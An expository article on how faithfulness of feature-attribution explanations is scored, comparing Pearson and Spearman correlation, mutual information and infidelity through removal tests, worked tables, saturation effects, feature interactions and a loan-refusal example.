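# Pearson correlation, Spearman rank correlation and mutual information as scores of explanation faithfulness

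## Attributions, prediction changes and the pairs being compared

A faithfulness score measures how well an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction matches the model's behavior. Large models have too many parameters for a person to follow their computations, so researchers have built methods that explain a single prediction by assigning a number to each part of the input. These parts, called features, may be entries on a loan application, words in a review or pixels in a photograph. A feature's number, called its attribution, is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to the prediction. To compute a faithfulness score, a tester removes features, records how much the prediction changes, and calculates one statistic, most often a correlation, from the attributions and the changes.

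*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. The attributions are the amounts each investment contributes to this total, $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. The multipliers 1.05 and 10 rank the investments in the opposite order because they measure how much one more dollar in each would add to the prediction.

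Both attributions compare the actual investment with an investment of zero. The value that stands in for an absent feature is called the baseline. Common baselines include zero, the feature's average over the data and, for images, a blurred copy of the image.

The investment example also shows what makes an explanation additive. As Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, define it, an additive explanation consists of a reference output plus one number per feature, and together these sum to the model's output. In symbols, the explanation approximates the model by

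g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where φ₀ is the output at the baseline, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and zᵢ is 1 if the feature keeps its value and 0 if the baseline replaces it.

The φᵢ are easy to find for a model that only adds up its inputs. They are less obvious for a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂. If both features equal 1 and the baseline is zero, the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each feature the average increase in output when it is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Here, whichever feature comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets ½.

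Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the rule has such standing because it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole change in output, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature without effect gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's shares. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^d combinations of d features being present or absent. This is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software samples the orders in which features are added instead.

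The shares still depend on the baseline. Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the shares to 0 and 1, because only the second feature then differs from its baseline value. In lending, this choice can affect which reasons a refused applicant is given. US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting them by Shapley value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reconstructs the procedure. The procedure uses an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, divides the difference between the two people's scores among factors such as credit history, and puts the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

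### Faithfulness and plausibility

A refused applicant may find the stated reasons sensible and still be misled about what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing about it would alert the judge.

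Many papers call faithfulness "fidelity". In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found the same term used for different formulas, and the same formula given different names.

A list of true importances to compare the attributions with is rarely available, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) note in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. People cannot supply one either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need the explanation. Labels written by annotators record what a sensible model ought to use, so comparing attributions with them measures plausibility. Judging by eye also measures plausibility, since viewers favour heat maps that match their own expectations, as Ancona and colleagues point out. If a heat map of a dog photograph highlights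 the grass, a viewer cannot tell whether the attribution method failed or the model is really using the grass.

An explanation's usefulness is weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could trust the output when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would not reflect anything the model did.

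The remaining evidence is indirect. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies are based on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

### The removal test

The most common proxy is to remove features and measure how the model's output changes. A four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues built for another purpose illustrates the procedure. It outputs 20 for the input under study and 0 when every feature is set to a baseline of zero.

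The tester chooses one or more features to remove and, because most models need a value in every position, replaces them with their baseline values. The tester then runs the model on the altered input and subtracts the new output from the original one. This difference, the prediction change, is positive if the removed features had raised the output and negative if they had lowered it. It is paired with the attribution sum, which is the total of the removed features' attributions. The tester repeats these steps with other features until there are enough pairs, then computes a single coefficient from them.

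The table gives eight such pairs for two explanations of the same prediction. Explanation P assigns the four features attributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and explanation Q assigns them 2, 4, 3 and 1.

| Features removed | Prediction change | Attribution sum, P | Attribution sum, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
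| 2 and 3 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 3 | 4 |

The first four rows follow the single-feature design, in which the tester removes one feature at a time and gets one pair per feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this design in 2018, correlating each feature's attribution with the drop in the probability of the predicted class.

The last four rows follow the subset design, in which the tester removes random groups of a fixed size and gets one pair per group. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness as the correlation between attribution sum and prediction change over subsets of one size. Four features have only six subsets of size two, but an image of 784 pixels has 306,936, so testers draw a sample. Ancona and colleagues drew one hundred subsets per input at each of several sizes, from a single feature up to about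 80% of them, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs. The design is still in use. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, reports it as an additional faithfulness measure. That version averages the attributions of the removed features instead of summing them, which doesn't change the correlation if all the subsets have the same size.

Explanation P is perfect on the first four rows but does badly on the last four, where its smallest attribution sum, 3, is paired with the largest prediction change, 19. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone barely changes the prediction because the remaining one is nearly sufficient, and the single-feature design cannot detect this. Ancona and colleagues found the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They compared attributions obtained by blanking one pixel at a time with attributions from Integrated Gradients,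 a method that averages the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input. When they deleted pixels in order of attribution, the one-at-a-time ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. The two designs therefore test different properties of an explanation, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

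Both also rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind heat maps and removal tests generally, and report it as a working assumption of the field without endorsing it.

The baseline matters here as much as it did for the attributions, and a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated. Blacking out pixels can produce images unlike any in the model's training data, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that removal is not always meaningful for ordinary image networks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that in a related family of tests, which delete or restore features in order of attribution, the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the baseline.

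### Logits and probabilities

The tester must also decide which output to record. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. Because the conversion is nonlinear, the same drop in the logit can give a large or a tiny change in probability, depending on where it starts, an effect known as saturation. A removal that lowers the logit from 0 to −2 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.12, while one that lowers it from 6 to 4 takes the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982.

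*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits because in many models contributions add up on the logit scale, as they do in logistic regression, whereas probabilities are not additive in general. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured drops in probability, while *H-Sets* measures changes in logits. On either scale, the tester has to measure the change for the class the model originally predicted, even if the model predicts a different class for the altered input.

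The choice of output scale also affects the attributions themselves. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions, computing separate attributions for the logit, probability and log-probability of each generated token (a word or piece of a word). Nguyen then compared how the three versions ranked the words of the prompt, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. An explanation computed on one scale and tested on another may therefore score lower because the tester changed the scale. Nguyen's rule is to score the same quantity that the attributions explain.

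### From pairs to one number

Once the features, the baseline and the output scale are fixed, the last step is to summarise the pairs of attribution sums and prediction changes. In the catalogue of explanation metrics kept by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Pearson correlation is the usual summary for such tests, with mean squared error as an alternative. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and whether the line rises or falls. Spearman correlation measures how closely the order of the attribution sums matches the order of the prediction changes, regardless of the distances between values. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, regardless of the shape or direction of the relation.

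The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can change how faithful an explanation appears. On the four single-feature rows of the table, explanation Q has a Pearson correlation of −0.10 and a Spearman correlation of 0.40, because it badly understates feature 1, whose removal dominates the Pearson calculation, but puts the other three features in the right order. The score also depends on which rows are used. Explanation P has a Pearson correlation of 1 on the single-feature rows and −0.82 on the two-feature rows.

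Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to the faithfulness requirement itself. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must represent the model's behaviour accurately, but attributions come with no statement of what they represent. One reader may take them as forecasts of how far the output will fall, another only as an order of importance. A score that suits the first reading can be too strict for the second, and one that accepts any relation may be too lenient for both. This leaves open which score should count as evidence of faithfulness.

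## What a Pearson correlation score tests

The formula for Pearson correlation determines which errors in an explanation lower the score. Suppose a tester carries out m removals. Let Aⱼ be the attribution sum for removal j and Dⱼ the prediction change that follows it. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Aⱼ − Ā)(Dⱼ − D̄) / √( Σ(Aⱼ − Ā)² × Σ(Dⱼ − D̄)² ),

where Ā and D̄ are the averages over all m removals. A removal adds to the numerator when its attribution sum and its prediction change are both above average or both below average, and it subtracts when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that all the pairs lie on one rising straight line.

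In the earlier table, explanation Q's attributions (2, 4, 3 and 1) average 2.5, and the single-feature prediction changes (12, 3, 2 and 1) average 4.5. Multiplying each feature's two deviations from these averages gives −3.75, −2.25, −1.25 and 5.25, which add up to a numerator of −2. The denominator is √(5 × 77), or about 19.6, which gives the r of −0.10 stated earlier. Feature 1 accounts for about 56 of the 77 units of squared deviation in the prediction changes.

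If all the attribution sums are equal, or all the prediction changes are equal, the denominator of r is zero and r is undefined. An explanation that gives every feature the same attribution therefore gets no score when every removal takes out the same number of features.

### Three scores built on correlation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a single-feature score based on probability drops, now often called the faithfulness estimate. They write only of "correlations", without naming the coefficient. DFKI lists the score under Pearson correlation, while Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, uses Spearman correlation by default. Two papers that report a faithfulness estimate may therefore have computed different statistics.

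Ancona and colleagues began with an exact property called sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every subset of n features, the attributions sum to the change in the prediction when those features are removed. With n = 1, each attribution must equal the effect of removing that feature alone. Occlusion-1, the one-at-a-time method from their digit experiment, satisfies this by construction. With n equal to the total number of features, the attributions must sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This case is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it.

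No method they studied satisfies the property at every n for an ordinary neural network, so they measured how close each one came. They computed r at each subset size n, using the sampling described earlier, to get a curve of r against n. In all their experiments, the curve for Occlusion-1 starts at 1 and falls steadily as n grows.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, reduces the curve to one point by fixing the subset size n. In symbols, the score is

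corr over all S with |S| = n of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline) ).

They justify it by arguing that the output change "should be proportional to" the attribution sum. They also concede that a random sample of subsets may estimate the correlation inaccurately.

Quantus implements this score with Pearson correlation as the default. For each input, it draws 100 random sets of 224 features, replaces them with black, and records the model's logits. A set of 224 is 29% of the pixels in a 784-pixel image of a digit but under half a percent of those in a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, so the same default tests much heavier damage on the digit. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* warns that the score is likely to be sensitive to the subset size, the baseline and the number of subsets. Quantus' version of sensitivity-n also uses Pearson correlation by default,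 but on probabilities instead of logits.

The documentation for faithfulness correlation describes a correlation between the average attribution of the removed features and the logit after removal. The averaging is harmless, but using the logit after removal would reverse the sign of r, because a large drop leaves a low logit. Higher scores are meant to be better, so an implementation based on that description should use the drop in the logit instead.

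The latest version of the toolkit, 0.6.0, dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *quantus*. It computes faithfulness correlation in batches. The developers compared its outputs with those of the preceding version over 30 random runs per sample. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* reports strong agreement in more than 90% of cases for the scores that involve random sampling, so scores from the two versions should be broadly comparable.

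### Why the test looks for a straight line

Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships, but it can test explanations of non-linear models such as neural networks because an additive explanation predicts a linear relationship. Removing a group of features from such an explanation lowers its total by exactly the sum of their attributions, so the explanation predicts D = A for every removal. If the prediction is right, the pairs lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 through the origin.

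Pearson correlation tests a weaker claim, that D = a + bA for some a and positive b. The proportionality that Bhatt and colleagues ask for is between the two in strength, since it allows any positive slope b but requires a = 0. In each case the straight line comes from adding attributions, so a model that departs from that line contradicts the explanation.

This argument applies only to attributions that represent contributions. In the investment example, the multipliers describe the model perfectly but rank the two investments in the opposite order to their contributions, so their correlation with the prediction changes is −1. Ancona and colleagues call such multipliers local attributions. A tester must multiply each one by its feature's distance from the baseline before using a removal test. Otherwise, the test will lower their score for not matching prediction changes that they aren't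 meant to estimate.

Some models are additive by design. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute a coefficient for each feature or concept, multiply the two, and add up the products. To remove a feature, the tester sets its coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This avoids unnatural inputs, but it guarantees that contributions to the model's raw score add up. A high correlation for these networks is therefore partly due to how they are built and how the test removes features.

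Ancona and colleagues proved (Proposition 4) that five attribution methods all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, the methods give identical attributions. The five are Occlusion-1, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input (the slope at the input times the input), DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass contributions backwards through the network.

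The first half of the proof covers linear models, where a feature's effect is its weight times its value, whatever the other features are, and each method returns that product. For the other half, suppose that removing features i and j together changes the output by something other than the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the feature's separate effect, and sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to the joint effect, so no pair of attributions can satisfy both. More generally, an explanation of four features has only four numbers to match the effects of 15 possible removals, which Ancona and colleagues describe as a lack of degrees of freedom.

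A single method can satisfy sensitivity-n at every n even when the model is not linear. The model f = x₁² + x₂² is not linear, but with a zero baseline its removal effects add up exactly, because each feature is either at its full value or at zero. Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients therefore satisfy sensitivity-n at every n. Gradient × Input does not, since it gives each feature twice its true contribution. Interaction between features prevents a perfect explanation, but curvature in one feature's own effect does not, as long as that effect adds to the rest.

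One network in the experiments, a shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative, came close to this ideal. On this network, all the methods agreed and r was at its maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues concluded that each word contributed to the output independently of its context. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave different results on a recurrent network, which had the same test accuracy (87.3%) but multiplies signals together internally. The high scores on the shallow network are therefore evidence about the model at least as much as about the methods.

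### What the coefficient ignores

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number does not change r, because r subtracts the averages and divides by the spreads. Adding the same number to every attribution does not change r either, as long as all the subsets have the same size. If the tester removes n features each time, adding k to each attribution adds nk to every attribution sum, and subtracting the average cancels it. If the subsets differ in size, the added amount varies and r generally changes.

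Because r is insensitive to scale, it is easier to average over inputs and compare between methods than a score that depends on units. Attribution methods produce numbers in different units, and models differ in the range of their outputs. Quantus divides attributions by their maximum before computing the score, which doesn't change r if the maximum is positive.

Other adjustments can change r. According to Ecosyste.ms, the default normalisation in Quantus treated positive and negative attributions differently until version 0.3.0, which could change r for any explanation that contained both. Quantus can also take absolute values, though this option is off by default. For attributions of 7, −2, −3 and −4 on the four-feature model, r is 1 with the signs and 0.85 without them.

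Those attributions also show a more serious weakness, which is that a high r at a fixed subset size does not establish that an explanation has the right signs. They are explanation P's values, 12, 3, 2 and 1, with 5 subtracted from each. The subtraction makes the values for features 2, 3 and 4 negative, which implies that these features worked against the prediction, although removing any of them lowers the output. The correlation with the single-feature changes is still 1.

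Correlations close to 1 do not by themselves show that inputs contain negative evidence or that a method can report it correctly, since shifted attributions would score equally well. Ancona and colleagues took such correlations, from methods that produce signed attributions, as a sign of both. Their deletion experiment is better evidence, because removing the pixels with negative attributions raised the output. On Inception V3, a larger image classifier, they found that the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of an attribution's effect.

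### Infidelity, a squared-error alternative

A score can penalise wrong amounts by measuring the distance between A and D directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation of Ancona and colleagues with a mean squared error, which they call infidelity:

INFD = E[ ( IᵀΦ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input x, Φ is a list of attributions per unit of input, and E is the average over the random changes. When I resets a group of features to their baselines, IᵀΦ is the sum of their attributions and infidelity is E[(A − D)²], where lower values are better.

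Yeh and colleagues replaced correlation for two reasons. They objected that it depends on second moments (variances and covariances) and is harder to optimise. They also wanted to test other kinds of change, such as random noise around a baseline, as well as resets to one fixed baseline. For images, they proposed removing square patches because deleting scattered pixels destroys little information while the neighbouring pixels remain. The same problem affects a correlation computed from scattered pixels.

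A short calculation relates the two measures. The mean of a squared difference equals the square of the mean difference plus the variance of the difference. With sd for standard deviation, the variance of A − D is sd(A)² + sd(D)² − 2r sd(A) sd(D). Rearranging gives

E[(A − D)²] = (mean A − mean D)² + (sd A − sd D)² + 2 sd(A) sd(D) (1 − r).

The terms on the right measure errors in the average level of the attribution sums, their spread, and their pattern across removals. Only the pattern term depends on r, so an explanation with r = 1 can have any amount of error in level and spread. The following table shows both measures for the single-feature removals, where the true changes are 12, 3, 2 and 1.

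| Explanation | Attributions | r | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P divided by 10 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 32.0 |
| P minus 5 | 7, −2, −3, −4 | 1 | 25.0 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | −0.10 | 25.5 |
| Equal shares | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | undefined | 19.3 |

Explanation Q's error of 25.5 consists of 4.0 for level, 10.7 for spread and 10.8 for pattern. Dividing P by 10 leaves its pattern perfect but gives it a worse infidelity than Q, so correlation and infidelity rank these two explanations in opposite orders. Equal shares also have a better infidelity than every explanation here except P itself, even though they don't show which feature matters. An infidelity value is therefore hard to judge alone, and it helps to compare it with the variance of the prediction changes, here 19.3, which is the lowest infidelity that equal shares can achieve in this design.

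Infidelity tests the relevant claim when a person reads an attribution as an amount, such as the number of points an applicant lost because of a short credit history. If the attributions appear as a heat map whose colours the software rescales before display, r is the fairer test, because most errors in level and spread don't affect what the viewer sees.

The two measures agree more closely once the tester recalibrates the explanation. If the tester chooses a and b to minimize the mean squared error between a + bA and D, the remaining error is sd(D)² (1 − r²). So r² is the share of the variance in the prediction changes that the recalibrated attribution sums account for. Squaring removes the sign of r, so a tester who reports only r² cannot tell a good explanation from one with its signs reversed.

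### The highest score an additive explanation can reach

When features interact, even the best attributions may not reach r = 1. The limit can be found from a least-squares fit of the prediction changes D, using a constant and one coefficient βᵢ for each removed feature. The fitted values are D̂, and R² is the share of the variance in D that they reproduce.

Least squares leaves errors, D − D̂, that have no correlation with the presence or absence of any feature in the removed set. They therefore have no correlation with any attribution sum, because an attribution sum is a weighted total of those presences. It follows that A has the same covariance with D as with D̂, whatever the explanation. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

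r(A, D) = r(A, D̂) × √R².

Since r(A, D̂) cannot exceed 1, r(A, D) cannot exceed √R². It equals √R² when the explanation's attributions are the fitted coefficients βᵢ.

The ceiling can be checked by hand using the four two-feature removals in the earlier table. Removing features 1 and 2 changes the output by 14, and removing 3 and 4 changes it by 19, a total of 33. Removing 1 and 4 changes it by 13, and removing 2 and 3 changes it by 15, a total of 28. Each total uses every feature once, so any additive explanation must make the totals equal. The best additive fit spreads the difference of 5 evenly over the four changes, missing each by 1.25. Its R² is 0.70, so the ceiling on the correlation is the square root of that, 0.84.

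Attributions of 5.75, 7, 9.25 and 8.5 reach that ceiling. On the same removals, explanation P scores −0.82 and explanation Q scores −0.07, so interaction accounts for only a small part of the gap between their scores and 1. The attributions that score highest on these pairs have a correlation of −0.85 on single features.

The formula separates two reasons for a low score. The factor √R², which is the ceiling on the score, depends on the model and the removals and is the same for every explanation. The factor r(A, D̂) measures how closely an explanation matches the best additive fit. If two explanations of one prediction are tested on the same removals, both scores are multiplied by the same ceiling, so it cannot change their order. Between models, however, a lower score may mean only that the model has stronger interactions. Reporting the ceiling next to the score would make such comparisons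 easier to interpret.

A low ceiling is still informative to a user of the explanation who wants to predict what removing several features will do, because it means that no list of one number per feature describes these removals well.

Some designs cannot reveal interactions. With single-feature removals, d attributions can match d changes exactly, so the highest possible r is 1 for any model, and Occlusion-1 always reaches it. The highest possible r is also 1 when all features but one are removed. Even at a fixed intermediate subset size, an interaction of equal strength between every pair of features adds the same amount to each prediction change, which does not affect r. If the sample has fewer subsets than features, a fit can also match the sampled changes perfectly by chance.

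### How the choice of removals favours particular methods

The least-squares fit also minimises infidelity when all the subsets have the same size. Yeh and colleagues show that the explanation with the lowest infidelity is

Φ* = ( E[IIᵀ] )⁻¹ E[ I ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ],

written here in its equivalent regression form. This is least squares without a constant term. At a fixed size the missing constant does not matter, because the fit can spread it evenly over the attributions. Correlation and infidelity therefore agree about which explanation is best in that design, even though the table shows that they can disagree about the rest.

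The formula requires the matrix E[IIᵀ] to have an inverse. In the four-pair example it has none, because adding an amount to the attributions of features 1 and 3 and subtracting it from those of features 2 and 4 leaves every pair sum unchanged. Several explanations therefore tie for the best score on these removals. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse, which selects one of the tied explanations.

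The optimal explanation depends on how the tester removes features. Yeh and colleagues show that Occlusion-1 is optimal if the tester removes one feature at a time. If the only removal resets every feature at once, any explanation that satisfies completeness is optimal. If the tester draws subsets of features with weights known as the Shapley kernel, the Shapley value is optimal. A test can thus favour a method because both use the same removals, so a win for Occlusion-1 on single-feature removals is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful.

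Shanklin and colleagues found a related result for Pearson correlation while reconstructing the Wells Fargo procedure for loan refusals. Let m be the number of factors that the procedure compares and k the number that the notice names. The reconstructed test replaces a random group of factors with the values from the approved applicant's profile and records how far the log-odds of default fall. It then correlates that fall with the fraction of the named factors that the group contains. The probability of drawing a group of t factors is proportional to

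1 / ( C(m, t) × t × (m − t) ),

where C(m, t) is the number of groups of that size. With four factors, this makes a particular single factor twice as likely as a particular pair.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of named factors, this correlation is a positive multiple of the factors' mean Shapley value plus a constant, so it ranks notices of the same length in the same order as their mean Shapley values do. The proof rewrites a factor's Shapley value as c × E[fall × presence] + C, where presence is 1 if the random group contains the factor and 0 otherwise, and the constants c > 0 and C are the same for every factor. Averaging over the named factors gives the expected product of the two quantities in the correlation. Because a group's weight depends only on its size, the means and standard deviations of these quantities are the same for every notice of length k. Turning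 the expected product into a correlation therefore subtracts one constant and divides by another. If the fall is the same for every group, the correlation is undefined and all the notices tie.

In an example from the same paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Under the Shapley weights, this notice has a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a notice that lists credit history and credit use.

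A bank that chose its reasons by Shapley value and then checked them with this correlation would always get a favourable result, because the check repeats the selection rule. Replacing one factor at a time reverses the result. Correcting either credit history or credit use alone removes the full 4 points, more than correcting either of the other factors. The notice that names credit history and credit use then has a correlation of 0.96, and the one that names delinquency and inquiries has −0.96.

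## How non-linear model responses change the score

A common objection to Pearson correlation is that neural networks are not linear, so even a faithful explanation need not produce attributions and prediction changes that fall on a straight line. This relationship can be non-linear for several reasons, which affect the score differently. The model's output may saturate, its features may interact, or the tester may introduce the non-linearity by comparing signed attributions with absolute prediction changes.

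### Saturation

Suppose a two-class model adds up its features' contributions on the logit scale, and five features contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These attributions are exact, because removing the feature worth 3 always lowers the logit by 3. But the tester records drops in probability. The table shows these drops for a model that starts at a logit of 4 (a probability of 0.982) and for one that starts at 8 (0.9997).

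| Attribution | Drop from logit 4 | Drop from logit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.0177 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.0471 |
| **Pearson correlation** | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| **Spearman correlation** | 1 | 1 |

Removing the last feature has 24 times the effect of removing the first when the logit starts at 4, and 82 times when it starts at 8. But r falls only to 0.89 and stays there however confident the model becomes, because the drops become nearly proportional to e^A − 1. A wider range of attributions lowers r further. With ten features worth 1 to 10, the limit is 0.72. Starting from a low probability also lowers r. From a logit of 0, the larger removals all bring the probability close to zero, and r is 0.91.

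A loss of 0.1 in r can change which explanation scores higher. For example, an explanation that gives the same five features attributions of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 30 reverses the order of the first four and exaggerates the fifth. Its r with the drops from a logit of 8 is 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.89 of the exact attributions. The fifth feature accounts for about 70% of the squared deviation in the drops, so exaggerating it raises r more than misordering the rest lowers it. The Spearman correlations are 0 for the distorted explanation and 1 for the exact one.

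Spearman correlation equals 1 exactly when some strictly increasing function h gives D = h(A) for every removal, because such a function leaves the order unchanged. In this example,

h(A) = σ(L) − σ(L − A),

where L is the starting logit and σ converts a logit to a probability. The condition also holds for groups of features, since their contributions add up before the conversion. Removing two features at a time from a logit of 8 gives an r of 0.92 and a Spearman correlation of 1.

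A tester who knows the curve can undo it instead of ranking. If the tester converts both probabilities back to log-odds, which are this model's logits, before subtracting, D equals A again and r returns to 1. This keeps the amounts that ranking discards, so the tester can also compute infidelity. Ranking is more useful when the tester doesn't know the curve.

With more than two classes, the log-odds of a class and its raw score can behave differently because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores, as the derivative in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) shows. If a removal lowers every class's score by 2, the probability does not change, but if it lowers only the predicted class's score by 1, the probability falls. The order of the changes can therefore differ between raw scores and probabilities, and then no increasing curve connects the two.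 Log-odds always preserve the order of the probabilities, but they are the right choice only if the attributions explain log-odds.

The condition also requires all the pairs to lie on one curve. Pooling the ten pairs in the table gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.59, although every attribution is exact, because removing 2 from a logit of 4 has a larger effect than removing 5 from a logit of 8. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of models that detect faulty machines by sound, pools in this way. It masks one frequency band at a time and, for each band and machine type, correlates the band's relevance with the prediction change across recordings. The study uses Spearman correlation to avoid assuming a linear relation, which removes the effect of a curve shared by all the recordings but not the effect of differences between their curves.

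Saturation affects the attributions as well as the test. For two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.018 at a logit of 4 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's output back to its internal components, attributes logits partly because the gradient through the conversion to probabilities vanishes when the model is very confident about the next token.

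The scale of measurement may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on image classifiers that contain a planted trigger. The methods performed consistently whether the benchmark measured changes in probabilities or in logits. Gradient-based methods did perform differently depending on whether the attributions explained probabilities or logits, although the difference narrowed as the number of classes grew. The benchmark measured fractional changes in the output, not correlations, so this evidence is only indirect.

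*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open language model can explain a closed one, compared squared Pearson correlation with Spearman correlation. The two gave similar results with one exception. Between perturbation magnitude and unsigned attribution, the pooled Spearman correlation was 0.489, while r² was 0.108 (|r| ≈ 0.33). A curved relation or a few extreme values could produce this gap.

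### Redundant features

Interactions between features are harder to correct for. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 is present. With all three present and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, because whichever of features 1 and 2 is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing.

Removing only feature 1 or only feature 2 doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to maintain it. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 0.3. The attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, while the prediction changes are 0, 0 and 0.3, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −1. If the tester removes two features at a time, the attribution sums are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8 and the prediction changes are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3, so both correlations are 1.

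The next table compares the Shapley values with two other explanations of the same output. Occlusion-1 uses the single-removal effects as its attributions, while "one-sided credit" assigns feature 1 everything the redundant pair contributes.

| Explanation | Attributions | r, one removed | r, two removed | r, all seven removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 0.86 |
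| Occlusion-1 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.23 |
| One-sided credit | 1, 0, 0.3 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The scores are exactly −1 and 1 only because there are so few features that each column of changes contains just two different values. The reversal is real, and it occurs because the Shapley values and the single-removal effects describe different things, and each subset size favours one of them. Interaction can limit how high r goes, but that does not explain the reversal, since one explanation reaches 1 in each of the first two designs.

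Removing pairs is not always better than removing single features. If feature 3 adds 0.7 instead of 0.3, the Shapley values score 1 on single removals and −1 on pairs. Removing features 1 and 3 takes out a total attribution of 1.2 but lowers the output by 0.7, while removing features 1 and 2 takes out 1.0 and lowers it by 1. The sign of the score can therefore depend on the subset size, which is a reason to report the score at several sizes, as Ancona and colleagues did.

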